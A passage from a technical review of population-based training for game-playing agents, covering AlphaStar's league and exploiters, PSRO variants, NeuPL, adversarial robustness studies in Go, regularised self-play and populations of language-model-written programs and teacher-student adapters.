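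Only the main agents have to be good all-round players, while the exploiters may be narrow specialists. DeepMind's October post compares the exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. A main exploiter looks for a weakness in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no agent in the league can beat. An exploit is one strategy among hundreds, so the average player would rarely select it. With prioritised sampling, a main agent that keeps losing to an exploit faces it often.

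The full run used a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Each of these 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, with 16,000 games running at once, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The three main agents then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, and rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

### The ablations

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in a smaller setting, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss games, and 10 billion training steps. The league contained only main agents, except in tests of the league's make-up. They rated each agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. They measured forgetting by the current agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

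| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling of past players | 1143 | 69% |
| Prioritised sampling of past players | 1273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised sampling | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play produced strong agents, but they forgot how to beat some earlier versions of themselves. On average, at least one past version beat the current agent in more than half of their games. Sampling only from past players nearly eliminated this forgetting but left the agents much weaker, as expected from the argument about diluted practice. The half-and-half mixture kept the advantages of both methods.

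The paper's Elo formula uses powers of e where the usual chess formula uses powers of 10, so a given rating gap implies a score closer to 50%. By the paper's formula, the half-and-half agent would score 51% against the self-play agent and 73% against the one trained by uniform sampling. Prioritised sampling added 130 Elo points over uniform sampling, equivalent to a 58% score, but made almost no difference to the worst win rate. Vinyals and colleagues report that prioritising also gave a stronger population and a less exploitable solution.

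The ablation runs covered only roughly the first 5% of the main run, which gave each learner about 190 billion steps, so a slow cycle would have had little time to appear. The 11,000 games per rating make measurement noise small, but they don't account for differences between training runs.

Adding the exploiters helped considerably. The last column gives relative population performance, which is the score a league gets against another population when both play equilibrium mixtures. A score of 50% means the two are evenly matched.

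| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

A main agent from the full league would score about 67% against a main agent trained without exploiters. I would discount this a little because some of the gain may come from extra training. Each exploiter is another learner with its own hardware, and Zhang and colleagues note that the three roles add a lot of computation. The test agents also included 20 league exploiters and 20 main agents from a full league run, and an agent that had trained with exploiters was more likely to have faced similar opponents.

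Human data had a larger effect than opponent choice in the ablations. An agent that trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149. Starting from the imitation network raised this to 1020, and adding a penalty for straying from human play raised it to 1400. Giving the agent a statistic that summarises the opening and units in a human game, with a reward for following it, added the last 140 points. In a separate test, letting the network that estimates the winner during training see the opponent's observations raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%.

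### What the Nash mixture was used for

Murphy's account differs from that of Zhang and colleagues on whether AlphaStar drew its opponents from a Nash mixture. In the published method, it did not. DeepMind used the Nash mixture to choose agents for a match and to report progress.

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar, trained for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the final agents were sampled without replacement from the league's Nash mixture, so a player who spotted a flaw in one agent would not meet that agent again. However, the mixture's guarantee requires an independent draw for every game, and without replacement even an agent with 90% of the weight could play only once. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move a camera around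 the map as people do.

In both versions of the project, the researchers also took the Nash mixture as evidence of progress, because at each point in training it put most of its weight on recent players. In the later run, for example, player 40 was created on day 20, entered the mixture immediately, and dropped out five days later, once newer agents dominated it. Vinyals and colleagues concluded that the league had little cycling or forgetting.

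The inference is sound for one kind of cycling. If the league had cycled through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, the Nash mixture would have kept giving weight to old players. The inference is weaker on three other points.

- **Missing strategies.** With only rock and paper in the league, the mixture always plays paper, the newest member. This looks like steady progress, even though scissors beats it.
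- **Forgetting by a single agent.** Suppose two recent agents tie with each other, and an old agent beats one of them in 75% of games but always loses to the other. An even split between the recent agents is an equilibrium, and the old agent gets no weight, although one of the two has forgotten how to beat it.
- **Family resemblance.** Successive copies of a main agent come from the same network about 11 hours apart, and close relatives tend to have a clear ranking even in a cyclic game.

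Vinyals and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors trios across the whole league, in which each agent beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter and about 200 made up only of main agents. There are more possible trios with an exploiter than without, but not 15,000 times as many. The main agents therefore formed something close to a transitive ranking, while there were many cycles among the strategies around them.

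Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against opponents from outside the league, which they had trained without exploiters to follow 17 chosen strategies. The share of these opponents that the main agents could beat rose steadily. The paper's examples of the strategies include the cannon rush, in which a player hurries to build gun turrets next to the enemy base. But Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent found in the published Battle.net replays that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. Either the main agent had not mastered the strategy or a human's version of it was different enough to work. Vinyals and colleagues say that the Battle.net games did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be by someone who played it repeatedly.

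### Later StarCraft leagues

Few groups had the computing resources to repeat AlphaStar's experiment. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a Zerg agent on 144 GPUs and generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They began with a small copy of AlphaStar's league that had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks.

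Han and colleagues argue that resetting exploiters worked poorly at their scale. A single exploiter training period as long as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days, and shorter periods left the exploiters too weak to challenge a main agent that trained continuously. They started some exploiters from networks that had specialised in particular human strategies, and let others continue from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. The main agent's mixture hardly changed, at 25% self-play, 60% prioritised sampling and 15% forgotten opponents. In week-long tests, the new roles made the main agents clearly stronger, though the league as a whole improved only slightly. After 57 days and some further changes to the learning method, the agent, which could see the whole map without moving a camera, lost one of 36 games against four Master and Grandmaster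 players.

The Tencent results are also relevant to a disputed sign of progress in the original league. The main exploiters' performance fell over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took to mean that the main agents were becoming robust. It could also mean that the exploiters had become worse at finding the main agents' weaknesses.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues report that the exploiters in their re-implementation of AlphaStar gradually stopped finding weaknesses. The researchers replaced most of these exploiters with ones that each pursue a fixed opening. Some start from the current main agent and refine an opening it already wins with often, while others learn an opening it plays badly. The researchers also trained every agent to predict the opponent's hidden units and rewarded it for scouting.

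The ROA-Star method and the AlphaStar re-implementation each ran for ten days on the same hardware, and both main agents were then tested against every player from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar re-implementation | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |

Average win rates show little of the difference between the methods. A main agent from the AlphaStar re-implementation won 70% of its games overall but only 1% against at least one opponent. The re-implementation used far less computation than the original, so the 1% figure can't be assumed to apply to AlphaStar. In a five-day comparison of the separate parts, the worst win rate was 6% for the re-implementation, 21% with the new exploiters alone and 50% for the full method.

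After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could study replays during the breaks. It finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. It led early against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned its habits, an effect that anonymous games on Battle.net could not show.

The most recent StarCraft work doesn't use a league. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (September 2026) had language models write complete programs that played StarCraft II without further help from the models. GPT-6 Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat. These results are not comparable with AlphaStar's, because the built-in opponents don't adapt and are far weaker than professionals. The choice of practice opponent still mattered. The best program developed against the hardest opponent won 59 of 60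 games across all ten difficulty levels, while those developed against the Elite level won at most one game in six at a harder level called Insane.

### Opponent pools in other games

Other researchers have mostly borrowed the sampling rule without the full league. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, includes a version with a single learner, which plays its current self in 80% of games and past copies of itself in the rest, chosen with the hard weighting at p = ½. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a program for a card game, uses the evenly matched weighting, on the grounds that a weak learner gains little from games it almost always loses. To keep the learner playing the other opponents too, it gives every opponent a small minimum weight and draws 30% of opponents uniformly. If Y trained this way against R, P, S and W, it would still meet W in about 8% of its games.

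*FightLadder* (2024), another fighting-game benchmark, uses the full set of roles, with a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. League training does not guarantee robustness. In a fighting-game test in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), a new agent trained only to beat a league-trained agent eventually won about 94% of their games. The work still concludes that league training and PSRO can make agents more robust, so agents without such training were presumably even easier to beat.

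Training against stored past versions doesn't always help. *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to chase and evade one another, compares self-play with uniform and prioritised sampling of past versions. Self-play's results against fixed opponents fluctuated during training, and the effect of the two sampling rules depended on whether the drone was chasing or fleeing. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current policy worked better than training against sampled past checkpoints, by one to three percentage points with one learning algorithm and four to six with another. Its explanation is that a pool of old checkpoints covers more opponents but gives the learner a less targeted challenge.

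## Imperfect responses, unseen opponents and the case for plain self-play

The theory behind both mixtures assumes that every new agent is an exact best response, and the Nash mixture also needs an accurate payoff matrix. In real training runs, a new agent is only an approximate best response because it gets a limited number of practice games, and the matrix is only an estimate from a limited number of test games. The population also contains only the strategies that training has found so far. Because of these problems, some researchers now prefer a modified form of self-play.

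### A fixed budget for a growing population

Training programs usually give each new agent the same number of practice games. If an agent plays 20,000 games against the average player, it plays each member 2,000 times in a population of ten but only 200 times in a population of 100. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for limiting the population in Simulation-Free PSRO, their method for estimating payoffs from practice games. In Leduc poker, the method did clearly worse without the limit. In theory, adding members can't weaken a population, but in practice it leaves less training against each opponent and makes the payoff estimates noisier.

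The optimiser, the routine that adjusts a network's weights, often keeps running averages of its recent adjustments. Most open-source versions of PSRO carry these averages over from one agent to the next. Liu and colleagues found that clearing them generally gave better results, so a published gap in results between two training mixtures could partly reflect an unreported optimiser setting.

### Noise in the payoff matrix

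Suppose each of two players has a separate population of M strategies, and a reliable result for one pairing takes K test games. Adding the Mth strategy on both sides then requires

(M² − (M − 1)²) K = (2M − 1) K

new test games. Liu and colleagues put the cost of training one response at about 10,000 games. With K = 1,000, testing costs more than training from the sixth round onwards, and round 100 needs 199,000 test games. Their own Leduc runs used at least 20,000 practice games per response, which would delay the crossover to the eleventh round. Ordinary PSRO took 1.8 times as long as their method in two-player Goofspiel, 2.6 times as long in Leduc poker and 6.2 times as long in three-player Goofspiel.

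Playing fewer test games saves time but adds noise, which shifts the computed Nash mixture. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 55% of games. The true Nash mixture plays each agent a third of the time. With only 100 games per pair, each measured win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

| Match | True win rate | Wins in 100 test games | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
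| A against B | 55% | 60 | 0.20 |
| B against C | 55% | 52 | 0.04 |
| C against A | 55% | 55 | 0.10 |

In a three-way cycle, each agent's Nash weight is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two, so the measured mixture plays A 12% of the time, B 29% and C 59%. This mixture is still fairly safe, since B, the member that does best against it, has a true win rate of only 52.4%. But it is a very different training target, because the next agent meets C five times as often as A.

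The sample can also show the wrong winner. This happens about 13% of the time for each pair, so about a third of the time the measured results contain no cycle. If C had won 52 of its 100 games against B, C would seem to beat both of the others, and the Nash mixture would be all C. The new agent could beat that mixture by playing exactly like B, which is already in the population. The theorem that a winning response is always new fails here because it assumes the matrix is correct. With 1,000 games per pair, the chance of picking the wrong winner falls below 0.1%. Training against the average player avoids the problem.

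Better estimation of the payoff matrix can replace some of the test games. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) ran PSRO with a budget to sample only 5% of the payoff entries each time it built the matrix. After twelve rounds on a synthetic game, exploitability was 0.024 with the paper's estimator and 0.113 with uniform sampling. On a version of Blotto, the figures were 0.082 and 0.293. All the methods used the same best-response oracle and began with the same strategies, so the difference came from the mixtures they chose. The games had only 21 strategies per player, far fewer than a real population could contain.

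### The whole population in one network

Stored agents are frozen and can't forget, but an agent in training can still forget as it learns to answer every opponent in the mixture. In ordinary PSRO, each new agent also often starts from random weights and has to relearn the game's basic skills. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) add in *NeuPL* that a designer can't easily tell whether an agent that has stopped improving has found the best response or is just stuck. Designers therefore end rounds on a fixed schedule, and undertrained agents enter the population.

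NeuPL stores the whole population in one network and trains all its members at once. The network takes a mixture as an extra input and learns to play a good response to it. Policy 2 trains against policy 1, policy 3 against the Nash mixture of the first two, and so on. If policy 2 can't beat policy 1, that Nash mixture is all policy 1, so policies 2 and 3 receive the same input and are the same policy. The number of distinct policies grows only when a new one gets weight in the Nash mixture. Every policy continues to improve, so no round ends too early.

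Training one policy can still change the others, but continued training on every mixture counteracts this.

Liu and colleagues tested NeuPL on running-with-scissors, in which two players walk around a grid collecting rock, paper and scissors. Each sees only a small area in front of it, and the game compares their collections at the end. A NeuPL population of eight beat PSRO populations of the same size in relative population performance, even when PSRO used twice as many training updates. Starting each PSRO agent from the previous one's weights didn't close the gap, and neither did doubling the training per round. Relative population performance doesn't show how exploitable either population was.

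A second experiment tested whether shared skills were the reason. New agents trained against fixed Nash mixtures, some starting from random weights and others with the perception and memory parts of a trained NeuPL network. Both kinds learned to beat a mixture of the first two policies, but only the agents with transferred parts learned to beat mixtures of the first four or seven. The agents that started from random weights failed against these larger mixtures despite long training. At least in this game, an agent could therefore fail to beat the Nash mixture because it hadn't learned how, even if the mixture was not an equilibrium.

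The number of distinct policies levelled off at about 12, even when the network had room for 32. In simulated two-against-two football, each policy trained mostly against the one before it, so NeuPL behaved much like self-play, as expected in a nearly transitive game.

#### A response to any mixture

NeuPL learns responses to only a few mixtures of its population. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extends it to every mixture. In some training games, the program draws a mixture at random from all possible ones, gives it to the network as input and draws the opponent from it. A designer who knows what mixture of opponents to expect can then give it to the network. In five-card Goofspiel, where the researchers could calculate exact best responses, the network came close to them when given the mixture.

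If the designer doesn't know which opponents to expect, the network can take the uniform mixture as input. The resulting policy is a response to the average player, not the average player itself, so it can watch its opponent and adapt during a game. In running-with-scissors, it did much better against random mixtures of the eight members than either the average player or the Nash mixture. In Goofspiel, it did only about as well as the Nash mixture. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that every Goofspiel bid counts immediately, while a player in running-with-scissors can observe before committing to a strategy.

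Training must include both the random mixtures and the Nash mixtures. The uniform-input policy did badly against eight opponents from a separate run when it was trained without random mixtures, and also when it was trained only on them. Unlike the Nash mixture, this adaptive policy has no guarantee against losing on average to some mixture of the population, so it suits a designer who cares more about winning against varied opponents than about the worst case.

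### Starting new agents from old ones

A designer can also keep separate networks and give each new agent a better start. *Fusion-PSRO* (Lian, 2024) takes the two or more networks with the most weight in the Nash mixture, converts their Nash weights to shares with a softmax function, and averages their parameters using those shares. Nash weights of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, become shares of 57% and 43%. The new agent starts from this average and then trains as in ordinary PSRO.

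In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, this way of setting new agents' starting weights lowered exploitability both for ordinary PSRO and for the version with a diversity bonus. In Liar's Dice, the new agents reached a higher reward than agents with other starting points, in about half as many games. The method adds no training computation because it changes only the starting weights.

Averaging parameters makes sense only if the networks are similar. Two networks can play identically but store the same skills in different parameters, and their average may then play badly. Lian lists this as a limitation, along with sensitivity to the number of networks in the average. The experiments support the method better than the theory does. The argument that the averaged network should do about as well as any member assumes that each network's share equals its Nash weight, but the softmax makes the shares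 much more even. With two networks, neither can have more than a 73% share.

### Opponents outside the population

Better training against the population still leaves a new agent vulnerable to strategies the population lacks. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured this vulnerability by freezing a trained agent, the victim, and training a new adversary solely to beat it. Earlier work had shown that practice against one such adversary protects a victim from that adversary but not from a newly trained one.

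The defence trains the main agent against n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. The opponents and the main agent take turns learning, and each gets 25 million steps, as does the self-play baseline. Five victims per method then each face three new adversaries, which train for up to 50 million steps.

In a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat the self-play victims, and almost twice as many to beat victims that had trained with 80 opponents. This defence also took 81 times as much training as self-play, because every opponent must learn too.

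Adversaries that trained for longer eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, but their average score against the self-play victims fell after 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training was unstable against self-play victims, some of which were hard to beat anyway. The larger population therefore made exploits slower to find, but the experiment doesn't show that it eliminated them.

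The other game, Simple Push, gave a clearer result with fewer opponents. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. Training against two opponents made the second player significantly more robust, and training against 16 gave no further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents a defence needs depends on how many broad strategies the game allows, which is similar to the argument that a population must be as large as a layer of the spinning top. Simple Push was a mild test, because their attacks worked only after they added a message channel that had no effect on the score.

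#### Strong Go programs

The Go program KataGo has such weaknesses despite its great average strength. Wang and colleagues developed the original attack, and one of them learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One added positions from known attacks to KataGo's training, another alternated between training an attacker and a defender, and the third used a different type of neural network. All three defended programs lost to newly trained attackers.

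The alternating defence is the closest to population training. Over nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Its training data still included games from earlier rounds, and the final defender won most of its games against each of the eight earlier attackers, so it had largely avoided forgetting how to beat them. But the ninth attacker won 42% of its games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many.

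A defender with a low exploitability score would resist both familiar attacks and new ones. In these results, training against past opponents protected the defender from attacks it had already met, but not from variations that a human would find easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues argue that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so a much larger and more varied set of attackers might be enough, though finding attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. The researchers also suggest PSRO as a possible remedy, but they didn't test it.

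### How regularisation changes self-play

Population training was originally a response to cycling in self-play. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), by Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, challenges the conclusion that a population is the best remedy. It concerns policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to good results. One of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is among the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning.

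Self-play with these methods can fail badly if nothing stabilises it. Regularisation does so by penalising moves away from a reference policy, often one that chooses every action with equal probability. In the earlier disc game, self-play with a step size of 0.1 moved about 37% further from the centre on every lap. If each step also includes a pull towards the centre, equal to 0.2 times the learner's distance from it and scaled by the same step size, the learner still circles. But each lap brings it about 60% closer to the centre, where no opponent can exploit it.

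A designer rarely knows where the equilibrium is, so the reference is usually wrong. Suppose the equilibrium is at the centre of a disc of radius 1 and the reference is at the edge. With a pull of strength 0.2, the learner settles about 0.2 from the centre, and its exploitability is also 0.2. Moving the reference to the learner's new position and repeating the process reduces the distance to about 0.04. A stronger pull makes this slower, and at strength 5 each repetition reduces the distance by only 2%.

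Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy gradient method from 2023, states the idea in one formula. In each situation, the new policy π maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and KL measures how different two policies are. The second term is the pull towards the reference ρ, with strength α. The third limits the size of the step from the current policy πₜ. Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO has a counterpart to every term, including a bonus for random behaviour that acts as the pull. They suspect that earlier researchers found PPO weak in these games partly because they set the bonus too low. Single-agent problems usually need less of it.

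### Seven thousand runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods on five games with hidden information. One was Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million distinct decision situations, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. The team wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in these games in under two minutes, so the results don't depend on how well an adversary was trained.

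The methods included neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, three generic policy gradient methods (PPO, phasic policy gradient and MMD), a regret-minimising method, and R-NaD, which uses a moving reference. For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 random settings with three runs each, then ran the best five settings ten more times each. In total, they did 7,000 runs of ten million steps.

The three generic policy gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in three of the games. In one version of hidden Hex, where the first player has a strategy that always wins, PSRO found an equilibrium in some runs but not in others. The methods ranked similarly in head-to-head matches.

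The study is strong evidence against the assumption that self-play needs a population in such games, but Rudolph and colleagues say they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of the study's five games are alike, and it used the original PSRO to represent dozens of later versions. One of those, Global PSRO, did far better than older variants in 13-card Goofspiel, but four of the five games in which Zhang and colleagues tested it are tiny, including Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player. A comparison on the larger games would be informative.

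The limit of ten million training steps may also have hurt PSRO, which has to divide them among successive responses, while self-play can use them all to train one policy. Preliminary runs suggested that every method was still improving when training stopped. The researchers also tuned methods that they expected to lose, though they gave each method the same number of settings and published all the results.

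#### Follow-up work

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, addressed part of the fairness problem by training the responses in PSRO and neural fictitious self-play with PPO too. Their own method, NashPG, is self-play that keeps one old version of the agent as an anchor instead of an opponent. The current policy replaces this anchor after a fixed number of updates.

In four games where exploitability can be calculated exactly, NashPG did as well as the other methods in the smallest game and was competitive or better in the other three. In Liar's Dice with five dice, Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it beat both population methods in head-to-head play, by average payoffs of 0.09 to 0.17. Its lead over MMD was too small to be reliable in two of those three games.

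Too little regularisation let noise in training disrupt convergence, while too much made MMD settle far from an equilibrium and NashPG approach one slowly. A strength of 0.2 worked well in both games where different strengths were tried. The idealised version of NashPG provably gets closer to an equilibrium at every stage, but the proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability. The neural version has no such guarantee.

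Yu and colleagues also replaced R-NaD's learning rule with PPO. This sometimes worsened performance in the two small poker games but substantially improved it in larger ones, closing much of the gap to NashPG. Like the result about clearing the optimiser, this shows that the learning algorithm can matter as much as the framework around it.

Some of this work still uses the average strategy. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, warns that in policy gradient self-play the latest policy cycles around the equilibrium and only its average over time converges. It therefore evaluates these methods by averaging each network's action probabilities over the later part of training. The warning applies most clearly when regularisation is weak, since strong enough regularisation lets the latest policy settle. Averaging this way also requires a table of every situation,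 which isn't feasible in a large game.

Neither comparison covers the kinds of games where stored opponents have worked best. In StarCraft II, for example, adding past players to self-play greatly reduced forgetting. Computing exact exploitability is infeasible there, as it is in Go, so nobody yet knows whether a well-chosen penalty would have worked as well as the stored opponents.

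## Language models in the population

Researchers use language models in population-based training either to write the programs that play or to play the games themselves. The program-writing projects below use zero-sum games, where a Nash mixture keeps its guarantees, but games in which language models teach, judge or attack one another usually aren't zero-sum.

### Policies written as code

In ordinary PSRO, each new agent is a network that needs a long training run. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces that run with a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program that plays the game. The prompt contains the rules and either the opponents' source code or a summary of how they play. The new program joins the population, the procedure recomputes the Nash mixture, and the loop repeats for 20 rounds. The simplest version accepts the model's first answer. Another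 asks for up to ten revisions while the program is losing to the mixture, and a third evolves many candidates with AlphaEvolve.

One test game was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 throws. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent, so a program has to spot patterns in its opponent's moves to win. Hennes and colleagues played each final mixture against 43 programs, mostly from past competitions, and recorded its mean score and its loss to its toughest opponent. The best version averaged 159.8 and lost to its toughest opponent by 37.7. PSRO with neural networks averaged −108.9 and lost to its toughest opponent by 423.2.

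AlphaEvolve, the most powerful search, produced the safest mixture, with a worst loss of 25.2, but it averaged only 50.5. Hennes and colleagues explain that the equilibrium gives weak opponents little weight, so a strong search optimizes mainly for not losing to strong opponents.

They also varied which opponents the prompt described. The table shows the mean score minus the worst loss, averaged over five runs.

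| What the model received | All opponents | The five with most weight | Only those above a minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with revisions | 84.5 | 122.1 | −125.8 |
| Summaries, with revisions | 67.7 | −44.3 | −26.4 |
| Code, first answer only | −54.3 | 30.9 | 7.4 |
| Summaries, first answer only | 63.5 | 55.8 | 46.9 |

Showing only the opponents with substantial weight was never the best choice. Hennes and colleagues suggest that this is because the equilibrium often puts almost all its weight on the newest program, which counters the one before it. The prompt then shows the model a single opponent, and the model writes a narrow program that other members of the population can beat. This is the overfitting to an equilibrium described earlier, but here it comes from the prompt, because every version still scored new programs against the full Nash mixture. The evidence is uneven,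 since the figure of −125.8 has a margin of about 100 either way, and the five-opponent prompt did slightly worse than the narrower one when the model revised its programs using summaries.

The stopping rule may also matter. Revision ends once a program no longer loses to the mixture, so a tie is enough, but a response is guaranteed to be new only if it beats the mixture. If the mixture is a single program, for example, a copy of that program ties with it and adds nothing to the population.

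The other game was Leduc poker repeated for 100 hands. Against an opponent that always calls, the AlphaEvolve mixture scored 110.3 and a near-equilibrium strategy scored 62.1. The mixture lost to the near-equilibrium strategy by only 4.4, while the neural version lost to it by 58.4. These results show that the programs can exploit obvious mistakes, but with only three test opponents, most of the possible weaknesses remain untested.

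### Solvers against problem generators

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* applies the loop to optimisation problems, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. One population contains solvers, programs that follow a rule of thumb, and the other contains generators, programs that create problems. The payoff is the percentage by which a solver's answer is worse than a reference answer. Solvers minimise it and generators maximise it, so the game is zero-sum. The generators' Nash mixture is the blend of existing problem types that is hardest for the existing solvers.

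The researchers ran the loop for eight rounds, with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing both kinds of program. They also tested a version of self-play that kept only the latest solver and generator. The table shows how much longer the tours were than the reference tours on a standard set of problems.

| Training problems | Up to 200 cities | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed type | 0.77% | 1.99% | 3.40% | 4.20% |
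| Latest generator only | 0.30% | 1.06% | 2.22% | 3.50% |
| Nash mixture of all generators | 0.23% | 0.67% | 1.73% | 2.82% |

Self-play accounted for between half and seven-eighths of the improvement, depending on the size of the problem, and the population added the rest. This extra gain seems real for the larger problems, but it isn't large compared with the noise, since the paper's main results for the same method differ from these by up to 0.3 points. Because the comparison removes the stored programs and the Nash mixture together, it can't show whether the average player would have done as well.

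The mixture became concentrated here too. In one bin-packing run, most of its weight was on a single generator, whose items look easy to pack at first but later leave awkward gaps, so the next solver was mainly a response to that generator. To limit overfitting, the researchers always drew some training problems from a simple fixed generator, which amounts to a probability floor for one member of the population. On the more structured problems, results were unstable when the fixed generator's share was very small, while a large share weakened the effect of the evolving generators.

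The population also takes more computing time. When both methods ran for 2,200 seconds, the full method's lead over training on fixed problems shrank to 3.99% against 4.20% on the largest problems, but stayed larger on the others.

A zero-sum payoff rewards a generator for any hard problem, however unlikely in practice. The equilibrium therefore protects against the worst mixture of existing generators, whose problems may differ from those a user needs to solve. The researchers suggest that later versions could also reward realism and diversity, but the game would then no longer be zero-sum.

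### Teachers and students

In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained populations of teachers, which write coding problems, and students, which solve them. Each member is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared 7-billion-parameter language model. A program checks the answers by running code.

The baseline, a single adapter that wrote problems for itself, learned to write ones it could reliably solve. By step 100, some of its programs only multiplied a number by three. In the population, a teacher gets more reward when a different adapter struggles, and its problems grew more complex throughout training.

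PopuLoRA rates every adapter and uses prioritised fictitious self-play to pair teachers with students of similar strength, instead of computing a Nash mixture. Every ten steps, it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered or merged copies of the best adapters. This keeps the population small, but it could discard a weak teacher that is the only one posing a certain kind of problem.

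Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared three population sizes. The table shows the students' average scores on five of the ten tests and the mean over all ten. Training lasted 200 steps, except in the largest population, which they evaluated after 100.

| Test | Single agent | 1 teacher, 1 student | 4 of each | 8 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 79.0 | 82.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 16.5 | 17.3 | 27.4 | 20.9 |
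| MATH-500 | 65.5 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 85.6 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 23.3 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| Mean of all ten | 42.3 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 42.5 |

The lone student beat the average student from the population of four on seven of the ten tests. The larger population caught up on the overall mean mostly through its scores on LiveCodeBench and Minerva. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the teacher from the student is the main source of the improvement. The table supports that conclusion, but it gives much weaker support for having several teachers and students. The paper's main text reports a lower baseline on most of the mathematics tests than its detailed table does, which makes the population's advantage look larger.

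#### A game that is almost zero-sum

A student scores 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The teacher scores 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of attempts that succeed. If every answer has the right format, the student averages 1.5ρ − 0.5.

These rewards don't add up to a constant, but they always add up to 1 if we multiply the teacher's reward by 1.5. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is best for the teacher, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

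One exception is a problem that no attempt solves. The teacher then gets 0 instead of 1, to discourage impossible problems, and the student gets −0.5. Both sides do badly, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. Invalid problems and badly formatted answers are also exceptions.

The table shows the consequences in a made-up population. The basic student is slightly better than the advanced one at easy problems but can't solve hard ones. Each cell gives the share of attempts solved, then the teacher's and the student's rewards.

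| | Basic student | Advanced student |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy-problem teacher** | 7/8 solved: 0.125, 0.8125 | 3/4 solved: 0.25, 0.625 |
| **Hard-problem teacher** | none solved: 0, −0.5 | 1/2 solved: 0.5, 0.25 |

The easy-problem teacher and the basic student form an equilibrium, because either one would do worse by switching alone. The hard-problem teacher and the advanced student form another. An equilibrium solver could return either pair, and the first is close to the collapse that the population was meant to prevent.

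A Nash mixture here still means that no player gains by switching alone, but its score is no longer a guaranteed minimum. The basic student's expected score is 0.8125 at its equilibrium but drops to −0.5 if the teacher changes to hard problems.

### Oversight leagues

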